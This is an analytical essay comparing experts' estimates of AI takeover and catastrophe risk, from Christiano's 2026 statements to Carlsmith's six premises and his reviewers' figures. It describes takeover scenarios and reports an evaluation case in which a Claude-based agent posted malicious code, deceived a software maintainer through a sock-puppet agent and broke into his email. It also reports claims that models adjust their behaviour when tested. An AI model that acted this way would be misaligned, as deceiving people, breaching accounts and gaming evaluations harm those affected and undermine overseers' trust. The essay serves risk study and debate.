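Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that training can give an AI goals that nobody intended, but for years he put the chance of a resulting catastrophe at about one in five. At OpenAI he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and worked on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and that autumn he began saying that an AI takeover could come within months.

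### Ten bad employees for every human

In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano described how he expected things to go wrong. He imagined an economy in which machines do almost all the important mental work, with perhaps 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of about human ability. If those systems wanted something different from what people want, it would be as if every human had ten bad employees.

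People would find it hard to take the work back from AI. Nothing else would do it as efficiently, so anyone who gave up AI would be at a serious disadvantage unless everyone else did too. People might also be unsure whether anything was wrong until the AI systems had seized what people would need to replace them. Christiano thought that, without great care, AI would by then be running most of the militaries that mattered.

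By default, he expected the world to "gradually drift off the rails" without a war, while people understood less and less of what was going on. He compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out which subordinate to blame. He thought violence was more likely if people noticed and tried to switch the machines off.

His 2019 post *What failure looks like* includes a more sudden version, which he called a correlated automation failure. AI systems that seek influence behave well for as long as this helps them gain it. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes some of them fail, and others stop cooperating because people can no longer restore order. The systems fail at the same time because they are all responding to the same change in their situation.

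Christiano told Filan that his guess for the expected loss of humanity's potential from misaligned AI was 10–20%, after allowing for the chance that alignment succeeds. He thought the loss would be close to total if alignment failed as badly as it could. His guess therefore amounts to a 10–20% chance of complete failure, or a higher chance of failures that leave something worth having.

### A problem open to ordinary research

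Christiano's middle estimate also came from his view of alignment research. In a 2016 post, reprinted on its tenth anniversary in *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026), he considered the possibility that developers would build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, which he called "prosaic" AGI. He thought nobody would know how to align it, and that building it might not make the problem any easier.

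Christiano concluded that if AGI might come from familiar methods, researchers can study how those methods go wrong without waiting for a future discovery. He rejected both the hope that people will work out alignment when they need to and the claim that useful work is impossible until they know more about what powerful AI will be like.

On this view, the outcome depends heavily on what people do, which is why his 2023 estimate of the chance of takeover rose to about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. He still thinks effort matters. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI developers could do a lot on their own to reduce the risk, including slowing down, although he thought reducing it to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination.

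### The statements of autumn 2026

A footnote to that statement, dated 9 September, gives a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year and 15% within three years. Two months later, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto organised by Geoffrey Hinton, by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge and pursuing their own goals, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after.

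Christiano said a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow things down, but thought the risk would be exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, adds that Christiano did not expect companies such as OpenAI to build as fast as they could. His coin-flip estimate was therefore for a worse case than the one he expected.

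In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) then asked him about the next year alone. Christiano answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions that slowed them much. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

| Date | Figure | Event | Time span | Condition |
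|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10–20% | expected share of humanity's potential lost to misaligned AI | none given | none |
| April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | no strict limit | none; allows for prevention |
| September 2026 | 4% and 15% | irreversible loss of control | one year and three years | none |
| November 2026, lecture | about 50% | AI takeover | three years | development as fast as possible |
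| November 2026, podcast | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | one year | none |
| November 2026, podcast | about 1 in 3 | superintelligence | one year | no slowdown |

Only the one-year figures for September and November are directly comparable. The rise from 4% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and Christiano once said his answers could vary by more than that, a factor of four, from day to day. If the figures are only rough, he may hardly have moved, since 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. But his language became much stronger over the same two months, and he pointed to new evidence, so his view probably did change.

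Reporters most often quoted Christiano's remark that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was "an AI accident". That requires only about a one-in-five chance of dying from AI, because heart disease, the leading cause of death in the United States, accounts for a little over a fifth of deaths. In 2023 Christiano estimated an 11% chance that most people would die through a takeover within ten years of powerful AI. The remark suggests that he has since roughly doubled that estimate, which would still leave it well below 50%.

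### Faster progress

His main reason for alarm is that AI systems are taking over AI research. In the September statement, he explains how this could create a feedback loop. Once AI does all the research, each improvement in training also produces more and better AI researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. Computing power might run short, or new ideas might become harder to find, but he thought the loop might be strong enough to overcome both. If so, six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate its research fully within 18 months. Christiano's own forecast ranged from several months to several years.

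Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month that autumn. These results are strong evidence that AI can now do original intellectual work, but weaker evidence about how soon it will be able to do everything else. Mathematics is unusually easy to train on because computers can check many proofs automatically.

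He also cited evidence that bears more directly on the feedback loop, a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Its uncertainty range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Three years would bring about four years' worth of progress at the old rate at the low end and nine at the high end, so the acceleration could be modest or alarming.

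Other forecasters changed their estimates in the same weeks. Dellinger quotes Buck Shlegeris, who gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would stop people living normally within a year. Shlegeris's event is broader than Christiano's because it includes major wars and the release of bioweapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks many people were catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier. If that is true of Christiano, his 4% in September was too low given what people already knew, and the jump in his estimate overstates how much the world changed that autumn.

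### Weak security

Christiano told Patel that security at the leading AI companies was too weak, which affects takeover risk indirectly. If a rival or a foreign government can steal a company's models, or the methods for making them, then a company that stops to fix dangerous models may lose its lead to someone less careful. Knowing this puts the company under pressure to continue. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano described a similar situation, in which the United States decides that further development is unsafe after an adversary already has the technology, as one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome.

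Constantin reports Christiano saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently broken into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He concluded that the companies should immediately stop improving their training algorithms, though he admitted that few people shared this view. He expected better security to take months, possibly six to twelve.

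In the lectures he worried that AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. If so, people would have to be ready to stop before they had clear evidence that they should. He said, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough."

### Models that game their grading

Christiano has long worried that a system trained for high scores will learn to pursue high scores, or something that usually goes with them, instead of what its developers intended. By September he thought recent incidents had shown that this risk was not just theoretical.

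In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) retells a case from his first lecture. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When a maintainer of the software got in the way, the agent tried to hide what it had done. It set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email.

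The agent did not need to be given a desire for power to behave this way, because deceiving the maintainer helped with its task. That supports Christiano's claim that rewarding success can teach a model to treat people as obstacles. It is less clear that such a model would try to take over, because the agent was pursuing a narrow result and might have stopped after achieving it. Developers may also struggle to settle that question by testing. Gibbs reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can tell when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator.

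### The risk implied by the figures

Christiano's two answers to Patel can be combined to estimate how dangerous he thinks a superintelligence would be. He gave a 10% chance of takeover and a one in three chance of superintelligence. If AI could take over within a year only by becoming superintelligent, the chance of takeover equals the chance of superintelligence multiplied by the chance of takeover if it arrives. Dividing 10% by 33% puts that last chance at about 30%.

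That figure is probably too low, because the one-in-three chance is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the 10% includes the possibility that somebody will. Including that possibility must bring the chance of superintelligence within a year below one in three. If it were one in four, the implied risk would be 40%, and if it were one in five, 50%. Using full-speed figures for both events also raises the result. If "significantly more" than 10% meant 15%, for instance, dividing by 33% would give 45%. The one-year figure also leaves out later takeovers, and a superintelligence that arrived in the eleventh month might not take over until the thirteenth.

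Other considerations lower the estimate. AI might take over without being superintelligent, in which case some of the 10% does not belong in the calculation. And someone who says "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" might say 5% if asked for a single number, which would reduce the 30% to 15%.

In the lecture, Christiano gave a 50% chance of takeover within three years at full speed. This provides a check that doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. If takeover requires superintelligence, the risk from a superintelligence built at full speed must be at least 50%, because takeover can't be more likely overall than it is given superintelligence. If he thought there was an 80% chance of building one in those three years, the implied risk would be about 63%.

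### Sooner, or harder to align?

His 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of takeover had no strict time limit. If he was almost sure then that powerful AI would arrive eventually, his estimate of the risk given its arrival was also close to 22%. Going from 22% to 30% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and going to 50% multiplies them by about 3.5. Both changes are within the day-to-day variation he acknowledges in his estimates.

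It is also unclear whether to start from the whole 22% or only the 15% for human-built systems, because a superintelligence produced by automated research might not count as human-built. A rise from 15% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

His timelines have changed far more. In 2021 he told Filan there was a 5–10% chance that within ten years AI would be doing most of what people do, much faster, and taking most of their jobs. He gave about 25% for twenty years and 50% for forty. Spread evenly, 5–10% over a decade is 0.5–1% a year. He now gives about one chance in three for a single year, at full speed, and for a more capable kind of AI. That is more than thirty times as high, so most of the rise in his near-term estimate comes from expecting powerful AI sooner.

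Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He writes that the world Christiano describes is, "except for the timing", remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. This is mostly right, though Christiano's view of how AI would take over has changed too. The drift he described in 2021 needed time for AI to spread through companies and armies. A takeover in 2027 would have to happen without most of that spread. In the lectures, he spoke of an AI recruiting human allies, setting people with conflicting goals against one another, and confusing the public about who was responsible.

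He also seems to have become more pessimistic about alignment itself. In his September statement, he cites its "continued difficulty", along with the pace of progress, as a reason for concern, and says he expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment. According to Patel's summary of the interview, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. In 2023, he put the odds of takeover at about even if nobody tried to prevent it. Companies racing at full speed would presumably still do some safety work, so he may now think the risk with moderate effort is about as high as he once thought it was with none.

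But an earlier date leaves less time for research, so it can make alignment look harder even to someone whose view of the problem has not changed. Suppose that in 2021 someone put the risk at 15% if powerful AI was at least ten years away and 40% if it came sooner, and thought there was a 10% chance of its coming sooner. Their overall estimate would have been 17.5%. If they then learned that it was coming next year, their estimate would rise to 40% without any change in their view of the problem.

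Christiano's advice suggests that much of the change in his own estimate is of this kind. In the lectures he proposed that developers not train bigger, smarter models until they were better able to slow down later, and he told Patel that the hope was for AI systems themselves to solve alignment during the acceleration. A pause of months makes sense to someone who thinks a little more time and better security would noticeably improve the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that lasts, because they think current techniques would fail anyway.

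## Estimates that express deep uncertainty

Christiano can say how much of his estimate comes from each kind of failure, but other proponents give a number mainly to convey that nobody knows what will happen. Geoffrey Irving, for example, puts the risk at 50% but writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he is "not claiming precision" and that his figure reflects several basic, unresolved debates about AI. He doesn't expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course, so he wants developers to pause now.

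Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Holden Karnofsky and Jan Leike have all expressed similar uncertainty, but they attached quite different numbers to it.

### Bengio's 20%

In 2023 Bengio said that he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", as quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. He based the figure on several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so unless he was rounding, something else must have lowered the figure.

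The missing input may have been the chance that people's defences would work. A few weeks earlier, in June 2023, Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* had invited experts to give probabilities for four statements, all of which assume no relevant change in regulation. The probabilities below are illustrations, not his own answers.

| Statement | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| A. Within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford | 50% |
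| B. If A is true, someone deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal | 30% |
| C. If A is true, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned | 30% |
| D. If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences prevent a catastrophe | 20% |

Bengio's formula for the overall risk is A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D). The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. With these numbers, that chance is 51% and the overall risk is 50% × 51% × 80%, or about 20%. If B or C were 80% likely instead, defences would have to work half the time to give the same result.

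He may also have allowed for new regulation, which the four statements rule out. In the FAQ he recommends averaging the result over the values that each probability might have, but that would more likely raise the figure than lower it, because the two inputs tend to be high together. If AI arrives early, people have less time to prepare. Suppose the two inputs reported in 2023 are equally likely to be both 80% or both 20%. The average risk is then 34%, while multiplying the average inputs gives 25%.

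The difference between 25% and 20% is small (odds of 1 to 3 versus 1 to 4). More importantly, Bengio gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. If it did arrive, his figures imply a 40% risk, close to Irving's 50%. In the FAQ, he was 95% confident that superhuman AI would take between 5 and 20 years. If AI arriving in the second decade were as dangerous as AI arriving in the first, his estimate for the full twenty years would be about 39%.

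Bengio's statements B and C also depend on how many people can use the AI, because they are about whether anyone on Earth misuses it. If a million people have access and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With a thousand people, it is 0.1%. This is why he writes that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. Yudkowsky would expect restricting access to help much less, since he thinks a single developer's first superintelligence would probably be enough to kill everyone.

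### Precaution without a number

Public lists still give Bengio's figure as 20%, but his views have changed a good deal since 2023. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had become more optimistic "by a big margin" over the previous year. He had founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system trained to judge what is true instead of pleasing people or pursuing goals. It could check other AI systems by estimating the chance that an action they propose would do harm. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the same system could also become a capable agent, with similar mathematical guarantees that it would not act on hidden goals.

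Bengio told Wiblin that, because he now sees a way to avoid losing control of AI by accident, the likelier catastrophe is probably that people use AI to concentrate power, perhaps in a worldwide dictatorship. But in September he told AFP that humanity was losing control of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). These views are compatible, because a safer design helps only if developers adopt it in time. Critics of Scientist AI worry that it will arrive too late, or that companies will prefer systems that act faster and more freely.

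Bengio could therefore be much more optimistic about alignment without lowering his overall estimate. In the illustration above, reducing C to zero lowers the risk from 20% to 12%. Then raising A to 100%, because AI has progressed so quickly, increases the risk to 24%. A greater fear of dictatorship would also raise B.

In recent interviews, he has argued from a threshold of acceptable risk instead of an estimate. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes him as saying that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction is "not acceptable". He told Wiblin that some informed people expect things to go well, others expect a catastrophe, and nobody knows who is right. He concluded that it is rational to do at least enough to reduce the greatest risks. His argument holds whether the risk is 5% or 50%, as long as nobody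 can show it is below 1%.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similar argument with an even weaker premise. The argument requires only a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop technology that they can't be confident humanity would survive. This premise is easier to accept than a 1% chance of extinction, because people might lack confidence in a technology that turned out to be harmless.

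The threshold argument makes a convincing case for doing something, but it doesn't settle how much to do. A 1% risk would easily justify funding safety research. A worldwide halt would give up or delay many benefits, including medical ones, so a government considering a halt would want to know whether the risk was nearer 1% or 50%. MacAskill and Yudkowsky could both accept Bengio's argument and still disagree about that.

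### Hinton's two figures

Answering questions at a METR event in June 2024, Hinton said he thought the existential risk was above 50%. He added that he didn't usually give that figure, because other people thought the risk was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he put it at 10–20%. The first figure is his independent impression, meaning what he believes from his own reasoning, and the second is his all-things-considered estimate.

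A simple average can produce a drop of that size. Suppose someone's own estimate is 55%, and four people they trust equally say 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%. The five figures average about 18%. Averaging the odds instead, by multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root, gives about 10%. This second method gives more weight to very confident people. If the most optimistic person said 0.01% instead of 1%, the simple average would still be about 18%, but the odds-based average would fall to about 4%.

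Hinton has since repeated the 10–20% figure but says it is not a forecast. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the figure was not based on science or research. Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview the next month. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports him saying that he was not predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said people would not get into a car if someone told them it had a 10% chance of rolling over. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

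Hinton has changed his estimate of when the danger will arrive more than his estimate of how likely it is. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports that he puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10–20%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that nobody really knew how to estimate the risk, but that 10% was reasonable and 1% would be silly. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he also said he had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

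A 15% risk over thirty years is about 0.5% a year, and over ten years it is about 1.6% a year. The total might stay at 15% if Hinton expects the same events sooner, but having less time to prepare ought to raise it. He has kept roughly the same figure, which fits his own account of it as a warning. By November he was telling a Toronto audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, according to Field.

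### How deference narrows the spread

When people adjust their estimates to account for other people's opinions, the published figures look more alike than the reasoning behind them. If the five people in the example above each moved halfway from their own figure to the group's simple average, the gaps between their estimates would halve, even if their reasoning differed as much as before.

| Own reasoning | After moving halfway to the average |
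|---|---|
| 55% | 37% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 1% | 10% |

The adjustment reduces the difference in odds between the highest and lowest estimates from a factor of about 120 to a factor of about five, although nobody has changed their mind about how AI works. A newcomer who averaged the adjusted figures would count some opinions several times and would hardly notice the person who started at 55%.

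Hinton's deference to others affects how his estimate compares with Yudkowsky's. A 95% estimate can't include much deference to people with low ones, since giving even a tenth of the weight to someone at 10% would lower it to 86.5%. Yudkowsky's odds are 76 to 171 times as high as those implied by Hinton's 10–20%, but less than 19 times as high as those implied by Hinton's own view, which is above 50%. Deference therefore accounts for a factor of at least four to nine, a large part of the apparent disagreement between the two men.

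Deference can also raise an estimate. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, a writer describes a trusted friend who knows much more about the AI companies, and concludes that the chance of disaster must be higher than previously thought. The effect of deference depends on whose opinions a person hears and trusts. Hinton evidently doesn't trust everyone equally, since he told the *Guardian* that Huang and those who agree with him are wrong.

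Deferring to people makes sense when they have evidence or skill that you lack, but less sense when you have studied their reasons and found a mistake. But for explaining why proponents disagree, independent impressions are more useful than estimates that defer to others, because they show where each person's own reasoning leads.

### From 10% to 90%

Public lists give an estimate of 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, a former executive director of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The range comes from a 2022 post in which he was rejecting other people's confidence more than offering his own estimate. The post discussed a "nearcast", a scenario in which developers build transformative AI very soon, in a world much like the present one. He wrote that the risk was far from easy to judge even in this easier case, and that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that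 scenario below 10% or above 90%.

Leike's range is even less deliberate, because he was agreeing with numbers an interviewer had chosen. In 2023, when Leike was helping to lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, the interviewer guessed that his own P(doom) was between 10% and 90%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Leike's reply: "That's probably the range I would give too."

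The range from 10% to 90% spans a factor of 81 in odds. It includes the estimates of Hinton, Irving, Christiano and Kokotajlo, but not Yudkowsky's or Carlsmith's original 5%. Kokotajlo is more tolerant of high estimates than of low ones. In 2023 he put the probability of doom at 70% and called people who gave less than about 20% "very unreasonable".

A wide range like this may partly reflect that ignorance doesn't imply any particular number. Someone with no idea whether AI will cause a catastrophe might say 50%. If they instead considered three steps and gave each an even chance, their estimate of catastrophe would be 12.5% if catastrophe required all three, and 87.5% if survival did. Yudkowsky lists what survival requires. Bengio's four statements describe the steps to a catastrophe, so an unsure person who uses them will tend to reach a lower figure.

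### Uncertain details and certain outcomes

Yudkowsky and Soares object that people can be unsure how something will happen and still be nearly sure of the result. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider many strange scenarios and conclude that most would still be catastrophic. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The warning is sensible even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend.

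The objection is sound, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. If 95 of a hundred equally likely scenarios end in catastrophe, not knowing which one will happen is no reason to say less than 95%. But people disagree about whether the number of catastrophic scenarios is 95 or closer to 30. People know what poison does because others have swallowed it, and nobody has that kind of evidence about superintelligence.

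Defenders of wide estimates reply that people should be especially cautious about predicting something unprecedented. An essay published by GE calls it absurd to put the chance that AI is a danger above 90%, and equally absurd to put the chance of a serious threat below 10%. UnHerd defends "significant uncertainty" by comparing the present with 1933, when people could also choose which experts to believe. In September of that year the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day or so Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This gives outsiders a good reason not to trust one confident expert, but a weaker reason to doubt a particular argument, because Szilard's confidence turned out to be justified.

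Novelty alone can't justify a minimum of 10% either. If ten new technologies each had an independent 10% chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving all of them would be only 35%, and few people think a 10% estimate was ever justified for electricity or antibiotics. The reasons for a high minimum have to be specific to AI. The GE essay mentions systems that might copy themselves, run faster than people and improve their own algorithms. Bengio adds that no earlier technology could have been smarter than its makers and built something even smarter than itself.

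Yudkowsky also relies on specific reasons, so the 90% limit must depend on how much anyone can trust those reasons. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is 99% likely if his argument is sound and 30% likely if it isn't. To reach 95% overall, they would have to be about 94% sure that the argument is sound. If they thought catastrophe was 70% likely even if the argument was unsound, they would have to be only about 86% sure.

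## Carlsmith's six premises and his reviewers' answers

Someone unsure how far to trust a long argument for catastrophe can split it into parts and give each a probability. Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which gives six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, where his team was trying to state the beliefs behind the grant-maker's AI work clearly enough for outsiders to check them. A dozen reviewers then considered the same premises, so readers can see where each reviewer disagrees with him.

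The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to show what the system would gain from power over people. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff or a single AI that dominates the world.

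| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
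| Serious failures | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, which is why Carlsmith can multiply them to get about 5%.

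Carlsmith took the timelines figure from his own forecast and from other research at Open Philanthropy, and his report doesn't argue for it. On incentives, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many jobs. His 20% doubt is mostly about whether collections of specialised systems could do those jobs instead.

Carlsmith found alignment difficulty harder to judge. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would not seek power in any situation, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters, and they have some control over those. He also thinks that ordinary testing would expose many problems unless the system actively hid them, and that developers would watch for deception. But some companies will be careless, and competition may push the others to take risks they recognize.

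If alignment is that hard and unsafe systems are that tempting, Carlsmith thinks serious failures are more likely than not. He has doubts mainly because smaller accidents might frighten people into acting first. Failures costing a trillion dollars, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, would still fall far short of disempowerment, and he doesn't think they must grow into it. He admits he hasn't thought much about his 95% for the final premise, which allows a small chance that AI systems take power and then create a good future.

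Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the six premises, such as one caused by a system built out of scientific curiosity. When he used low and high figures for all six premises, he got overall probabilities of about 0.1% and 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

### What he has said since

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He left the original six probabilities in place, so the note doesn't show which had changed. Shorter timelines alone would not explain the rise, because raising his 65% for timelines to 100% brings the product only to 7.9%. Unless he now gives much more weight to catastrophes outside the list, at least one other figure must have gone up. The disempowerment figure is a good candidate, because he said in a published exchange with Nate Soares that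 he had been thinking of revising it. He thought he might have underestimated the chance that a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI would lose control completely. Raising that figure from 40% to 78% would by itself bring the total to 10%.

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says that the technology such companies are building has a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's future. That could mean anything from 10% to 99%. This estimate has no deadline and doesn't exclude catastrophes without power-seeking AI, so it is compatible with his 2022 estimate.

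He does say he has become more pessimistic. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for aligning superintelligence, and concluded that it depended on either getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. People would be lucky if they turned out not to need rapid scientific advances. Otherwise they would have to rely on weaker AI systems that might be working against them and whose work they could hardly check.

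A more recent essay by Carlsmith, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, still treats human extinction or disempowerment as a realistic result of failing to slow down, but gives no overall estimate. The extinction risks of 50%, 60% and 10% in the essay are assumptions in a simple model of a race between two countries, not his forecasts.

### The reviewers' figures

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews from people with a wide range of views. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) collects the twelve that reviewers agreed to publish in that form, including two that Carlsmith added in 2022 and 2023. The reviewers included Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI. The philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad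 and David Wallace also wrote reviews.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Serious failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
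| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
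| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares preferred a version with three premises, which gave him 77%, and he thought even that was a bit low. The table instead uses six figures that he chose quickly for comparison. Kokotajlo's 65% is his overall judgement; his six answers multiply to only 44%. The twelfth reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, gave no figure for alignment difficulty and had a total below 0.001%.

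The highest total in the table is more than three million times the lowest, but most of that gap is due to Thorstad, a sceptic who thinks it extremely unlikely that alignment will prove so difficult or that people will permanently lose power. Without him, the ratio falls to about 170.

Of the people in the table, Carlsmith and the six reviewers with totals above 3% most clearly take AI risk seriously. They differ most over disempowerment and serious failures, where the highest answer is 2.4 times the lowest, and almost as much over alignment difficulty. The ratio is 2 for incentives, about 1.5 for timelines, and 1.25 for whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Timelines matter more among the people with lower totals, since Wallace, Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner all thought it unlikely that anyone could build APS systems by 2070.

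People can also reach the same total for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both gave about 2%. Wallace doubted that APS systems would arrive, but thought that serious failures would probably lead to disempowerment. The engineer was 90% confident that the systems would arrive, but gave serious failures only a 10% chance. Dividing each person's total by their timelines figure gives their estimate of the risk if the systems do arrive, which is nearly 20% for Wallace, about 8% for Carlsmith and between 2% and 3% for the engineer. Wallace thinks such systems would be more dangerous than Carlsmith does, although his total is less than half as high.

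The reviewers may disagree more than the table suggests, because they had read Carlsmith's figures before giving their own. Nine of their answers are identical to his, including four of 80% on incentives. Some of this is probably coincidence, since people like round numbers, but some may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, avoided this by choosing his own figures first. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that they came to 3%, or about 4% after he decided his figure for serious failures was too low. His result was still close to Carlsmith's, but one person's answers aren't enough to tell how much Carlsmith's figures influenced the others.

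### How moderate differences add up

Aschenbrenner's overall probability is about a tenth of Carlsmith's, though he gave the same answers on incentives, alignment difficulty and serious failures. His probabilities were lower by a factor of 2.6 on timelines, 2 on disempowerment and 1.9 on catastrophe. None of these differences is extreme, but they multiply to about ten.

Aschenbrenner's main objection, in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), was about disempowerment. He argues that the many other powerful systems and institutions in the world would keep a power-seeking AI in check. He compares such an AI to China, which in his view is badly misaligned, has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and controls the world's second-largest military, but which other countries still contain. If an AI began causing havoc, he thinks governments could stop chip shipments and fire missiles at its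 data centres.

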